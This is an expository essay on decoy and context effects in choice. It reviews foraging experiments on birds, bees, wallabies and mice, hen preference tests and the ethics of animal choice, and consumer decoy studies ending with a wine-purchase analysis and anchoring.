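A person can read a description of each option before choosing, but an animal has to learn about the options by trying them, often hundreds of times. If one of them is a poor food, the animal ends up less well fed. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, argue that this difference in hunger could cause what looks like a decoy effect. A bird that chooses differently because it is hungrier is no more inconsistent than a diner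 who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner and ice cream to lamb afterwards. This is state-dependence, a change of choice caused by the chooser's condition and not by the set of options itself.

To test the idea, researchers trained European starlings to peck coloured keys that delivered different amounts of food after different delays. A 60-second pause followed each trial.

| Option | Units of food | Delay | Units per second of delay | Units per minute, including the 60-second gap |
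|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large reward | 5 | 10 s | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Quick reward | 2 | 4 s | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Large decoy | 5 | 20 s | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Small decoy | 1 | 4 s | 0.25 | 0.9 |

The ratio of food to delay predicts starlings' preferences well, and by that measure the two main rewards are equal and the two decoys are equally bad. But a bird that keeps getting the large decoy eats about four times as much from it per minute as a bird that keeps getting the small one. So if the two decoys have different effects, the cause could be either the comparison between the options or how much the bird has eaten.

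Schuck-Paim and colleagues separated these causes with three groups of birds, each of which went through a high-intake and a low-intake treatment:

- Ten starlings never saw a decoy. They got free food in the amounts that each decoy would have supplied. They chose the large reward more often in the low-intake treatment (p < 0.008).
- Six starlings trained with the decoys and had no correction for what they ate. They showed the same tendency (p = 0.06).
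- Six more trained with the decoys, but extra food brought both treatments up to the same total over the same period. The difference disappeared (p = 0.68).

To equalise intake, the experimenters calculated the most a bird could obtain in each block of nine trials in the richer treatment. Twice per block, in both treatments, they topped the bird up to that amount and added any missing delay.

They also compared trials with two lit keys and trials with three within the same treatment. A bird was equally well fed in both, so any change had to come from seeing the decoy. They found no significant change, even among the birds whose intake was uncorrected. However, when they compared those birds' two-key trials in the low-intake treatment with their three-key trials in the high-intake one, the quick reward's share of choices rose (p = 0.049), which would have looked like a failure of regularity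 if they had run only that comparison.

The large reward is the better one once the time between trials is counted. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that well-fed birds take the quick reward more often because an extra unit of food is worth less to them, so they lose less by giving up the large one. The well-fed birds were also slower to start pecking, so they may simply have been paying less attention. Other studies have found the opposite effect, with hungrier animals taking the quicker reward, which makes it hard to correct for hunger after the fact.

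The experiment shows convincingly that feeding can change starlings' choices as a decoy would. It is weaker evidence that they don't respond to decoys at all, because an experiment with six birds per group could easily miss a modest effect.

### Which results hunger can explain

The objection applies well to an earlier experiment by Waite on grey jays. One group first chose between one raisin and three, and the other chose between two options of one raisin each. Both groups then chose between one raisin a short way down a tube and three raisins further in, where the jays were presumably in more danger. The jays that had only been offered single raisins were more willing to go further in for three. Waite took this as an effect of context, but these jays had collected only about 25 raisins each by then, against about 62 for the others, and a bird with a smaller hoard has more reason to take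 a risk.

This explanation also applies to the 2002 hummingbird study, and it explains the birds' choices better than the usual account of decoys. With the decoy present, the birds made some of their visits to a flower that supplied much less energy. If they didn't make up for this by feeding more often, they would have been hungrier, and so more inclined to choose the flower with the higher energy gain. That was the large flower, and their preference did shift towards it.

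The 2003 results are harder to explain by hunger. Ten microlitres at 30% and 30 microlitres at 10% contain roughly the same amount of sugar, so both decoys should have left the birds about equally short of energy. Yet they shifted the birds' preferences in opposite directions. Schuck-Paim and colleagues point out that the volume of water also matters to a hummingbird, and that no one had checked the intervals between feeds, so hunger could still be part of an explanation that includes more than calories.

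The objection is much weaker when the chooser doesn't have to eat the options before choosing. It can't explain the results from students choosing between gambles or people judging the size of stars on a screen. It also fits slime mould poorly, since slime mould typically touches all the foods and then moves towards one, without long training on the decoy. Schuck-Paim and colleagues don't claim that hunger explains every inconsistency.

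*Individual differences in decision making by foraging hummingbirds* (2014) describes a later experiment in which wild birds chose between a large flower and a sweet one, sometimes with one of two inferior flowers added as a decoy. A decoy effect should have shifted a bird's choices towards the large flower with one decoy and towards the sweet flower with the other. Instead, each bird shifted towards the same flower whichever decoy was present. That flower differed between birds, which counts against hunger as the explanation, and neither energy gain nor the decoy effect readily explained the pattern.

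### Effects that depend on the attribute

Decoy experiments usually use options that differ in two attributes, but in *Context-dependent decisions among options varying in a single dimension*, Morgan, Hurly and colleagues offered hummingbirds flowers that differed in only one. When the flowers differed in the sugar concentration or volume of their nectar, the birds' preferences depended on which other flowers were available. This did not happen when the flowers differed in the length of the tube the bird had to reach into.

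In *Economic foraging in a floral marketplace* (2024), Hemingway, DeVore and Muth found a similar split in bumblebees. They gave 55 bees a choice between a flower that always held nectar with 30% sugar and one that held nectar with 50% sugar half the time. They then added one of two decoys for some bees, while a control group kept choosing between the original flowers.

The first decoy had 20% sugar and held nectar three quarters of the time, so it was worse in both respects than the reliable flower but not the sweeter one. It raised the bees' preference for the reliable flower relative to the sweeter one, compared with the control group (p = 0.042). This violated independence but not regularity, since the reliable flower's share of all visits fell slightly. The second decoy had 40% sugar and held nectar a quarter of the time. It was predicted to increase preference for the sweeter flower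 but had no significant effect, though the bees that had visited it most did shift in the predicted direction.

In a second experiment, with 48 bees, the flowers differed either in sugar concentration or in how often they were full, but not both. Without a decoy, the bees gradually learned to prefer 50% sugar to 30%. Bees that also visited a 20% flower did not make that shift, so the 20% flower seems to have kept the 30% flower attractive. Adding a flower that was rarely full had no such effect on the choice between a flower that was sometimes full and one that was always full.

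Hemingway and colleagues think the difference may come from how quickly a bee can judge each attribute. A bee detects sugar within milliseconds of tasting it, but has to visit several flowers to learn how often they are full. A hummingbird may likewise need longer to judge the depth of a flower than the sweetness of its nectar. Starlings did not respond to context when the options differed in the probability of food. The explanation fits these results quite well, but it was devised after they were known.

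Hemingway and colleagues report that fruit-eating bats changed their preferences between fruits when the choice set changed, while frog-eating bats, which hunt by listening for calls, ignored an acoustic decoy. Results can also vary within a species. *Temnothorax* ants can be inconsistent when choosing between nest sites, but *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* notes that whole colonies satisfy independence in some situations.

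### Decoys that an animal can't have

A decoy can also be better than the other options but unavailable. Psychologists call this a phantom decoy. According to *A phantom decoy shifts wild forager decisions in a natural environment* (Jarvis, Banks and colleagues, 2026), phantom decoys have moved captive capuchin monkeys, honeybees, cats and túngara frogs towards the available option most like the decoy.

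Jarvis and colleagues tried the same thing with wild swamp wallabies in an Australian forest. They prepared two foods that the wallabies liked about equally, one plain and one sugary. A third, rich food resembled the plain one but had 2.8 times as much nitrogen, which is scarce in a wallaby's diet. After two days with all three foods, the experimenters put a mesh lid on the rich one so that the wallabies could smell it but not eat it.

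The wallabies shifted towards the sugary food, the one least like the rich food, but across the group the difference between treatments was not significant (p = 0.28). A separate analysis treated each feeding site as if it belonged to one animal. Sites where a wallaby had chosen the plain food without the decoy were more likely to show a switch than sites where it had chosen the sugary food (p = 0.044). The experiment did not measure how often wallabies switch between two visits without any decoy, so ordinary variation may account for some of the switching.

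When offered two foods at a time, the wallabies preferred the rich food to each of the others, both before and after the main experiment. When they could eat all three, they chose the rich food first in only eight visits, fewer than for either of the other foods. An observer who saw only these visits would have ranked their favourite last. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that a third food, on top of the plants and smells of the forest, was more than the wallabies could process.

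In *Phantom decoys alter perceived missed opportunity costs and increase risky foraging decisions*, Parker, Price and colleagues (2026) used phantom decoys to make wild house mice take risks. In large outdoor enclosures, they put some trays of seeds under vegetation and others in the open, where a mouse feels exposed. At half the feeding patches, they also fixed a metal shaker beside the trays, containing peanut butter, oats and honey that the mice could smell but never reach.

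At patches without a shaker, the odds that a seed remained in the morning were 97% higher in the exposed trays than in the sheltered ones. Adding a shaker cut the odds by about half in the exposed trays and made no difference in the sheltered ones. Hunger can't explain this, because the mice ate none of the decoy and the same animals had access to both kinds of patch. Parker and colleagues argue that attraction to the smell can't explain it either, since it should have increased feeding in every tray. The evidence was weaker when the analysis also included enclosures with no shakers (p = 0.06).

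They then tried the shakers on traps in farmland. Traps with a shaker at the entrance had nearly twice the odds of catching a mouse as traps with only wheat inside, but the estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 3% higher odds to almost four times the odds. A shaker inside the trap did about as well as one outside, so the smell of peanut butter alone may have attracted the extra mice.

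### Why a rule that fails in the laboratory may work in the wild

A hummingbird that compares flowers on volume alone, or on sweetness alone, does not have to convert both into a single measure of value. If that saves effort and nearly always leads to a good flower, natural selection could favour it even though it sometimes produces inconsistent choices. The inconsistency may do the bird very little harm. In the 2002 experiment, the birds' relative preference shifted towards the flower that supplied more energy, and Bateson and colleagues avoided calling the behaviour maladaptive.

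The other options can also be informative, as when the snails gave a diner information about the steak. Food in nature tends to occur in clusters, so a mouse that smells peanut butter it can't reach has some reason to think the place is good and to keep searching there. Some plants save resources by producing flowers with no nectar, which still attract pollinators because other flowers on the same plant have it. Parker and colleagues interpret the mice's response to the shakers in a similar way. What a forager gives up by staying in one place depends on what it believes is available elsewhere, and an inaccessible food can change that belief.

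In a model by the biologist Alasdair Houston, which Bateson and colleagues discuss, the value of taking one food depends on how much the animal can expect to gain afterwards. That depends on which other foods are around and how often the animal will choose them by mistake. Under this model, a food has no fixed value, and a well-adapted forager should make some inconsistent choices.

These explanations are plausible but easy to fit to almost any result. Before running their experiment, Parker and colleagues acknowledged that an inaccessible food might make a patch seem either better or worse than the alternatives, so the opposite result would also have fit the theory. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* borrows a more useful approach from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, which is to ask in which environments a rule of thumb will work and in which it will fail.

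For the mice, part of the answer is that the rule works where the smell of food reliably indicates food nearby, but not where someone has put the food in a shaker. Parker and colleagues call this misinformation and recommend it for controlling pests. So even if the rule is a good adaptation to the wild, it can mislead an animal whose surroundings someone else arranges.

### How far the experimenters could steer

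Experimenters generally chose options that their subjects already liked about equally, because a small effect is easiest to detect there. Even so, the effect was usually modest. In the 2002 hummingbird study, the large flower's share of visits to the two main flowers rose from 59% to 66%. Four of the 16 birds changed which of the two they visited more, three to the large flower and one to the sweet one.

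The decoy never became the birds' favourite. With or without it, they ranked the flowers on average by how much energy each supplied. Nothing in these experiments suggests that adding a bad option could make a hummingbird give up a much better flower for a much worse one. Adding a third food did make the wallabies neglect the best one, but it seems to have made their choices haphazard, so it would be of little use to anyone who wants a particular result.

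Feeding the starlings changed their choices more reliably than showing them a decoy. A few units of free food shifted their preference between the two rewards, even though the options stayed the same. An observer who recorded only the keys and the pecks could not have known that the food caused the shift.

The experimenters had the most trouble predicting the direction of a shift, which a keeper would have to get right to produce a particular choice. But although the hummingbirds in the 2014 study differed from one another, each bird was consistent. Someone who had watched a bird respond to one decoy could have made a good guess at how it would respond to the other.

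## What does an animal's choice tell its keeper about what it wants?

Animal-welfare scientists control an animal's inputs as closely as the experimenters who used decoys did, but they do it to find out what the animal wants so that its keepers can provide it. A hen can't say whether it minds living in a cage, so researchers watch whether it walks out when given the chance. They decide beforehand where it can go, how it lives before the test and how many chances it gets. These decisions affect what the hen chooses, even when the researchers mean well.

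### Preference tests and demand tests

In a preference test, researchers give an animal access to two or more options and record which one it chooses, or how it divides its time between them. This ranks the options but doesn't show how strongly the animal prefers one to another. Time spent can also be a poor measure of how much something matters to the animal. A hen spends much less of the day drinking than scratching at the ground, but it would die without water.

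A demand test measures how strong a preference is by making the animal work for access, such as by pecking a key or pushing open a heavy door. The researchers then make access harder and watch how the animal responds. For example, if a hen visits a patch of litter and a perch equally often when each visit takes 10 pecks, they might require 20 pecks and see whether it still visits both equally often.

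| | Daily visits at 10 pecks | Daily visits at 20 pecks | Fall in visits | Pecks spent at the higher price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litter | 20 | 18 | 10% | 360 |
| Perch | 20 | 8 | 60% | 160 |

The hen seems to value the perch and the litter equally when reaching them takes less effort, but when it takes more, she gives up most of her visits to the perch and hardly any to the litter. Researchers can run the same test with food to get a benchmark for how hard the animal will work for something it needs.

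### Hens that could choose an outside run

In *Do hens suffer in battery cages?*, the biologist Marian Dawkins (1977) gave hens continuous access to both a commercial battery cage and a large pen, and they showed no preference. Dawkins found this surprising and suggested that the hens may not have seen the two as different enough. Both were indoors, and the pen differed mainly in being larger and having wood shavings on the floor.

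Given a choice between a cage and an outside run, the hens clearly preferred the run, but their earlier housing strongly influenced their choices. Hens that had been living outside had a very strong preference for the run, while hens from battery cages preferred it only once they had got used to it. If Dawkins had stopped after the battery hens' first few choices, she would have had much weaker evidence that they wanted to go outside.

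Hens with opposite histories came to prefer the run, which is better evidence of what hens want than either group's choices would be alone. Dawkins could have given the battery hens a taste for the run by letting them get used to it, but if hens simply preferred whatever they had experienced most, the battery hens should have kept choosing the cage. Dawkins also tested how strong the preference was by making hens choose between the run and food, and between the run and the company of other hens.

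Later experiments made hens give up one thing they liked to get another. *Welfare and the structure of a battery cage* (Dawkins, 1978) found that hens preferred a larger cage to a smaller one and a grass floor to a wire one, but chose a small cage with grass over a larger one with wire. *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens* (Dawkins, 1981) found that, to reach litter, hens entered cages in which they could hardly turn round. Someone who saw only that the hens chose the small cages might wrongly conclude that they prefer less space.

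Dawkins concluded in 1978 that farmers could improve hens' housing considerably even where they couldn't give the hens much more space. This is useful advice, but the tests behind it offered only cages, so they don't show that hens with grass floors would no longer want a run.

Earlier housing doesn't always affect what an animal prefers. *Letting Chickens Be Chickens*, Faunalytics' summary of the research on cage size and grass floors, reports that hens from battery cages and hens from outdoors did not differ significantly in their preferences for either. The study had only 16 birds, so it could easily have missed a difference. Three of the birds preferred wire to grass, and a farmer who followed the majority would give those three the floor they liked less.

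### Pigeons that chose less food

Dawkins's battery hens made a better-informed choice after they had tried both options, but pigeons can keep choosing the option that gives them less food even after hundreds of trials. In *Maladaptive choice behaviour by pigeons*, Zentall and Stagner (2010) offered pigeons a choice between an option that gave two pellets on average and one that always gave three. When a bird chose the two-pellet option, one of two coloured lights came on. One colour appeared on 20% of these trials and was always followed by ten pellets, while the other appeared on 80% and was never followed by any. The three-pellet option also turned on a coloured light, which was always followed by three pellets.

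*Do Pigeons Gamble?* (Zentall and Laude, 2013) reviews an experiment in which the lights came on right after the pigeon chose, ten seconds before any food, and the pigeon could not change the outcome. It also reviews two earlier experiments in which the options differed in how often they supplied food.

| Poorer option, with lights that announced the outcome | Better option | Choices of the poorer option |
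|---|---|---|
| Food on 50% of trials | Food on 75% of trials, unannounced | 69% |
| Food on 20% of trials | Food on 50% of trials, unannounced | 97% |
| 10 pellets on 20% of trials | 3 pellets on every trial | 86% |

With the choice shares in the last row, a pigeon gets 0.86 × 2 + 0.14 × 3 = 2.14 pellets per free choice, 29% less than if it always chose the three-pellet option.

In the second experiment in *Maladaptive choice behaviour by pigeons*, the two-pellet option still gave ten pellets on 20% of trials, but its lights no longer indicated which trials those were. The pigeons now reliably chose the three pellets, so neither the size of the ten-pellet reward nor a preference for risk can explain why they had chosen the two-pellet option when its lights did indicate the outcome.

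### Why the lights affect the choice

Pigeons avoided the three-pellet option even though it involved no uncertainty. This counts against the possibility, which Laude, Pattison and Zentall (2012) discuss, that pigeons in the earlier experiments avoided the better option because it left them uncertain whether food would come.

Zentall and Laude think the light that signals food becomes attractive in itself. It has the advantage of appearing immediately, ten seconds before the food. On this account, the pigeon compares how reliably the lights predict food and largely ignores how often they appear. Smith, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons*, tested this by making the food light rarer. At first, both options gave food half the time, but only one signaled it in advance. The pigeons strongly preferred that option, and continued to do so when the food light appeared on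 only 25% and then 12.5% of trials. At 12.5%, the option gave them a quarter as much food as the other.

The pigeons seem to give little weight to the light that means no food, though they see it so often that it should put them off. One suggestion was that they look away from it, but the preference remained when Zentall and his colleagues replaced it with a diffuse light that was very hard to avoid seeing.

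A rival explanation is that animals find it rewarding to resolve uncertainty, even when they can't use the information. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* cites as evidence that pigeons and starlings choose the informative option even when it supplies 80% less food, and that rats will give up at least 20%. However, the light for no food resolves just as much uncertainty as the light for food. In an experiment that Zentall and Laude describe, a short gap before the light for food made the informative option less popular, but a gap before the light for no food did not. This suggests the birds value the signal that food is coming more than the information itself.

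The timing of the choice also matters. McDevitt, Pisklak and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal context effects on suboptimal choice*, start from the idea that a light is attractive if it signals a shorter wait for food, and that a light that signals food has extra value when food is uncertain. If the pigeon has waited a long time to choose, either option brings it closer to possible food, so that extra value should matter less.

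Ten pigeons chose between an option that gave food on 20% of trials, with informative lights, and one that gave food on 50% of trials, without them. When a single peck registered a choice, the birds chose the poorer option 92% of the time. When they had to keep pecking until a timer ran out, after 30 seconds on average, this fell to 20%. In a second experiment, the figure was 96% with an average wait of 1.7 seconds and 6% with a wait of 35 seconds. The researchers had predicted this reversal, and explanations based only on the probability of food don't obviously account for it.

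In one of the 30-second groups, 43% of the first pecks went to the poorer option, compared with 20% of all pecks. An observer who recorded only first pecks would have thought those birds had almost no preference.

If pigeons enjoy finding out what will happen, a keeper who removes the lights gives them more food but takes away something they want. If the good light merely attracts their pecks, they may lose nothing when the keeper removes it. The choice percentages can't show which explanation is right, because a pigeon could choose the poorer option 86% of the time for either reason.

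In the University of Kentucky's *Gambling Truths Found in a Pigeon Peck* (2010), Zentall suggests why such a habit might have evolved. Going towards things that predict food often makes an animal in nature more likely to find it, though pecking in the laboratory can't make the good light appear more often.

### Checking the answer

Hunger and housing also affected the pigeons' choices. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* reports that hungry pigeons tended to choose the poorer option and less hungry ones the better option, so the birds that needed food less got more of it. Pigeons that spent a few hours a day in a large cage with others were also less inclined to choose the poorer option, but Zentall and Laude note that they came to choose it almost exclusively after extended training.

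Repeating a test therefore doesn't always bring an animal closer to the choice that serves it best. Repetition helped the battery hens because they had yet to learn what the run was like. The pigeons' long experience seems to have made the good light more attractive instead. Researchers who repeat a test have to work out what changed between the first choice and the last.

A related problem is that an animal deprived of something may choose it eagerly at first and then lose interest. Its first choice can therefore exaggerate how much it would want the thing if it always had it. McDevitt and colleagues kept their pigeons at about 85% of the weight they would reach if they ate freely. Hunger is good for getting pigeons to peck, but it limits what the results show about well-fed ones. To check for this, researchers can test the same animals before and after they have had plenty of food or litter.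 The starling experiments went further and equalised what the birds ate.

The effect of limiting an animal's options is easier to check, by adding options or combining their features differently. Dawkins's hens showed no interest in leaving the cage for an indoor pen, but they did want to leave it for a run. Someone who wanted to defend cages could test only battery hens, on their first day, and offer them only the indoor pen. Every hen would be free to walk out, and the tester could truthfully report that the hens had no preference for leaving.

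Even a well-designed test shows only what attracts an animal now, which may not be good for its health later. Researchers therefore also measure the animals' physical condition. Hughes and Dun (1984), in *Production and behaviour of laying domestic fowls in outside pens*, found that hens in outside pens had better feathers and weighed more than hens in battery cages. The outdoor hens spent much of their time grazing, pecking and scratching at the ground, and dust-bathing. They laid 337 eggs each in 560 days, against 378 for the caged hens, but their eggs were heavier. Apart from the number of eggs, which matters more to the farmer than to the hen, this evidence is consistent with the choices of Dawkins's hens.

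An animal's choices and its health don't always agree. In *Gambling-like behavior in pigeons*, birds choosing freely earned just over half as much food with signals for winning as without them. Physiological measures can also be ambiguous, since stress hormones rise during mating and exercise as well as during fear. When choice and health conflict, more measurements can't settle how much each should count, so the keeper has to decide.

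### When should a keeper do what the animal chooses?

Suppose a hen has lived in a battery cage since it was a chick. Its keeper opens a door to a grassy run, and the hen stays in the cage.

Yeates (2018), in *Why Keep a Dog and Bark Yourself?*, argues that we should respect an animal's choice to the extent that doing so is in its best interests. People are often poor judges of those interests, because they don't know what the animal feels, know less about its situation than it does, or are biased, and this is a reason to respect its choice. Choosing may also be good for the animal, either because a lack of control is unpleasant or because the animal learns from choosing. Yeates adds that keepers may often do best to set up situations in which animals can make better choices.

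On this view, the keeper shouldn't drag a frightened hen outside or treat its first refusal as final, but could leave the door open for a few weeks so the hen can learn about the run at its own pace. The condition about bias is harder to apply. A farmer who profits from cages is a biased judge, which is normally a reason to rely on the hen's choice instead. But the hen prefers the cage because the farmer raised it there, so relying on its choice doesn't remove the farmer's influence.

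The philosophers Angie Pepper and Rich Healey argue in *Interspecies Justice* that an animal has a right to decide a matter for itself if it has a strong enough interest in doing so and is competent to decide. In their view, nobody may then override its decision for the sake of its welfare, much as a surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses. Animals can't consent, because consent means intentionally waiving a right, and they have no concept of rights. But they can assent by willingly going along with something, and dissent by struggling, hiding or refusing.

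In one of the paper's examples, a man invites a stray cat named Hubert indoors, but Hubert sometimes prefers to sit in the snow. The man should leave him there because Hubert understands life outside, even though he might get frostbite or be hit by a car. But the man may catch Hubert to vaccinate him against a deadly virus, since Hubert can't understand what the vaccine is for. Hubert's resistance is still a reason not to vaccinate him, but other reasons can outweigh it.

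An animal's assent is valid only if it is voluntary and the animal understands enough about what is on offer. Assent is voluntary only if the animal has a real chance to refuse and nobody obtains its assent by threatening violence or deprivation. The caged hen doesn't yet meet these conditions, because it has never been outside and doesn't know what it is turning down. Pepper and Healey compare an animal in this position to a patient whose doctor hasn't explained the operation. The animal keeps its right to decide, and the keeper should inform it if possible, which for a hen means letting it experience the run. Carrying the hen outside would be quick but might override its dissent, so leaving the door open is again the better method.

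A hen that explores the run for a month and still goes back to the cage is a harder case. It can judge which place feels safer, but it probably can't foresee what years on wire will do to its body. Under Pepper and Healey's account, the hen could therefore have authority over where it spends the afternoon but not over where it lives. Their conditions cover what the hen understands and whether it can refuse, but don't directly address how it came to like the cage.

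### Changing what an animal wants

Wilcox (2022), in *The Harm of Desire Modification in Non-Human Animals*, deals with that earlier stage. Wilcox argues that changing an animal's desires can be a harm in itself, even though animals can't reflect on their desires. Many philosophers think that changing a person's desires can undermine their autonomy because it bypasses their ability to reflect on what they want. Since animals lack this ability, the standard view is that changing their desires does them no harm in itself.

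According to Wilcox, an animal normally forms a desire in stages. It tries something, finds it pleasant or unpleasant, forms a belief about it and comes to want or avoid it. An animal that bites into a sour fruit can spit it out and look elsewhere, so its choices help determine what it experiences and therefore what it later wants. Brain surgery that implants a desire skips these stages. Conditioning an animal that can't get away keeps the stages but removes its control over what it experiences. He argues that both methods make the desire less the animal's own, and that this harms the animal even if it feels no pain and would be just as content afterwards. He treats this harm as a reason against changing an animal's desires, though other considerations may outweigh it.

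The main alternative to Wilcox's view, associated with the philosopher Bernard Rollin, is that an animal's good consists in living as its species naturally does. This easily explains why it is wrong to make a hen prefer a cage, since the hen would give up scratching and dust-bathing. Wilcox objects that individuals differ, and gives the example of a wild polar bear that regularly played with a sled dog. He also objects that, on this view, all that matters about a desire is what it is for, so if a keeper used surgery to give a hen a perfectly natural desire, nothing would be wrong with the result.

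A farmer who confined chicks so that they would grow up to choose cages would be doing what Wilcox describes. Most farmers who use cages want cheap eggs and have no such plan, but their hens have just as little control over what they experience, so the argument seems to apply to them too. It may then apply too widely, since no chick chooses where it grows up, and one raised in a fenced run can't leave either. A hen in a run has more to approach or avoid than a caged hen, so the difference may be one of degree, and Wilcox admits that the boundary is vague.

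His account also doesn't settle what the keeper should do now. The harm lies in how the hen came to prefer the cage, and forcing it to like the run would repeat that harm. But the keeper could scatter grain outside and leave the door open. Wilcox thinks training a dog to walk calmly with biscuits is harmless because the dog can refuse them. The hen can refuse the grain too, as long as there is food in the cage. If the keeper empties the feeder first, the hen can refuse only by going hungry. Pepper and Healey's rule against deprivation would exclude this, and Wilcox's test needs a similar rule if the freedom to refuse is to protect the hen.

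## How much does presentation change what consumers buy?

A shop usually sets out one shelf, price list or web page for everybody, so it can't adjust the arrangement to each buyer. Researchers' estimates of how much these fixed arrangements change what people buy or agree to range from almost nothing to more than 80 percentage points. The size of the effect depends largely on whether the arrangement changes how people compare the options or how easily they can refuse one.

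### The first decoy experiments

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets. Two numbers described each option. One beer, for example, cost $1.80 for a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, while another cost $2.60 and was rated 70. The researchers could add any of four decoys to favour the cheaper beer. The last column gives the average effect of each type of decoy across products.

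| Decoy, compared with the cheaper beer | Price | Quality | Gain in share for the favoured option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same price, lower quality | $1.80 | 40 | 13 points |
| Same price, much lower quality | $1.80 | 30 | 13 points |
| Higher price, same quality | $2.20 | 50 | 4 points |
| Higher price, lower quality | $2.20 | 40 | 8 points |

Only about 2% of choices went to a decoy, yet decoys raised the share of the option they were meant to favour by 9 percentage points on average. The gain varied from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for televisions, and the share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons. The decoy beer rated 30 for quality did not have a larger effect than the one rated 40, although it should have if decoys worked only by stretching the range of quality.

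Those figures compare different groups of students. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys, which gave 552 pairs of choices. In 69 pairs, the student chose the favoured option only when the decoy was there, and in 40 only when it was absent. So about a fifth of the pairs were inconsistent, but most of that was probably ordinary wavering. The decoys seem to have added the difference of 29 pairs, or about 5% of all pairs. Huber and colleagues suggest the effect was weaker here because students remembered and repeated their earlier answers.

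### The replication dispute

Two papers challenged the attraction effect in 2014. In one of them, *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, Yang and Lynn (2014) tried 91 times to produce it across 23 product classes and got only 11 reliable effects. When words or pictures distinguished the options, decoys worked no more often than chance would predict.

*The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 38 studies, some of which presented the same options in two ways. The chance of winning a gamble appeared either as a percentage or as the shaded part of a wheel, and a television's picture quality appeared either as a rating or as a photograph.

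| Study | Presentation | Favoured option's share without decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, 507 people | Percentage | 14% | 28% |
| | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Gambles, 791 people | Percentage | 21% | 37% |
| | Wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions, 240 people | Rating | 33% | 57% |
| | Photograph | 53% | 35% |

The fall in the last row may have been due to chance (p = 0.07). A repeat with 4,033 web users found no effect with photographs and a clear one with ratings. Across the project, decoys worked in four of the five tests that used only numbers, but in none of the 27 in which people could experience at least one attribute, for example by tasting a drink or looking at a view. In one of those 27, the share of people choosing the normal grape Kool-Aid fell from 53% to 39% when a watered-down version was also offered (p = 0.06), perhaps because the weak drink put people off grape.

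Frederick and colleagues also tried to repeat the best-known demonstration, which Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making* presents as evidence of how manipulative such designs can be. The psychologist Dan Ariely offered 100 students a web subscription to *The Economist* for $59 or a print and web subscription for $125, and 32 chose print and web. He offered another 100 students the same options plus a print-only subscription for $125. Nobody chose print only, but 84 chose print and web. When Frederick and colleagues gave these options to 256 picnickers, 26% chose print and web without the print-only option and 23% chose it with that option. Among 2,003 web users, adding the print-only option lowered the share choosing print and web from 25% to 21%, but 18% of those offered print only chose it, so many may not have read the options carefully.

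Huber, Payne and Puto replied in *Let's Be Honest About the Attraction Effect* (2014). According to Rath and colleagues, the reply gives two reasons for failure besides the strong prior preferences and unnoticed decoys mentioned earlier: people may weigh the attributes differently, or have strong feelings about the decoy itself. A study with any of these problems may find no effect even if the effect is real.

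The reply could explain many of the failures with drinks and films, since people often have firm tastes in both, but it explains the failures with gambles less well. In the study with 791 people, the decoy had the same chance of winning as the favoured gamble but a prize of $30 instead of $33, so people looking at the wheels could probably still tell it was worse. The null result from the later film experiment, which tried to avoid these problems, is also hard to reconcile with the reply. *Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice* describes the effect as frequent with numbers, typically weaker with pictures and sometimes reversed.

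Attempts to use decoys for good causes have also had mixed results. *Decoy Effect on Consumers' Purchase Behaviors in Relation to Meat Products* (Xu, Yu and Chen, 2021) describes one experiment in which adding an expensive vegetarian dish didn't lead more people to choose the vegetarian dish it was meant to promote. In another, a decoy didn't get smokers to commit to more meetings on quitting. The paper's own study of 810 consumers in Wuxi, China, did find that decoys increased choices of chicken and pork from better-treated animals. One decoy was the same free-range chicken at 33 yuan instead of 30. The options were presented as short lists of attributes and prices, a format that tends to produce the decoy effect.

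A seller therefore can't count on a decoy to work, but the seller often decides whether buyers see a rating or a photograph. An online shop that shows prices and star ratings in a table is much closer to the conditions of the 1982 experiment than a market stall is.

### Decoys in the wine aisle

Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, looked for the decoy effect in 3.6 million wine purchases that 755,158 loyalty-card customers made at a British grocery chain between August and October 2019. They measured quality by the wines' average ratings on Vivino, a wine-rating app.

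The records showed what each customer bought but not what was on the shelf. The researchers inferred the options from other purchases, assuming that everyone who bought wine at the same shop on the same day could have bought any of the wines sold there that day. They took 20 pairs of popular wines that sold about equally well, one cheaper and the other better rated. For each inferred shelf, they calculated the average price and rating of the remaining wines and checked whether one wine in the pair was both cheaper and better rated than that average.

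When neither wine beat the average on both counts, customers split evenly between the two. When the cheaper wine did, its odds of being chosen over the better wine rose by about 8%, which moves an even split to roughly 52:48. When the better wine did, its odds rose by about 4%, to roughly 51:49. The effect also grew with the share of other wines that one of the pair beat on both counts.

The shift nearly disappeared among customers who bought wine often. They may have known what they liked, or bought the same bottle out of habit without comparing it with the others. Devine and colleagues estimate that a shift of 1–2% towards more expensive wines would have brought in about £19,000 over the three months across the sets of wines they analysed.

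With so much data, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the chain didn't assign wines to shops at random, so shops with different selections may also have had different customers. The analysis adjusted for the number of wines, their prices and ratings, and whether it was a weekend, but shops can differ in other ways. The method also misses any wine that nobody bought, which would include decoys that only steered customers to other wines. The study makes it plausible that decoys affect real purchases, and suggests that the effect in an ordinary shop is much smaller than the 9 points found in 1982.

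### Arbitrary anchors

An anchor is a number that influences a later estimate or bid. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six goods, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each good at that price. They then stated the most they would pay for each. The bids had real consequences because the rules allowed some students to buy a good based on their answers.

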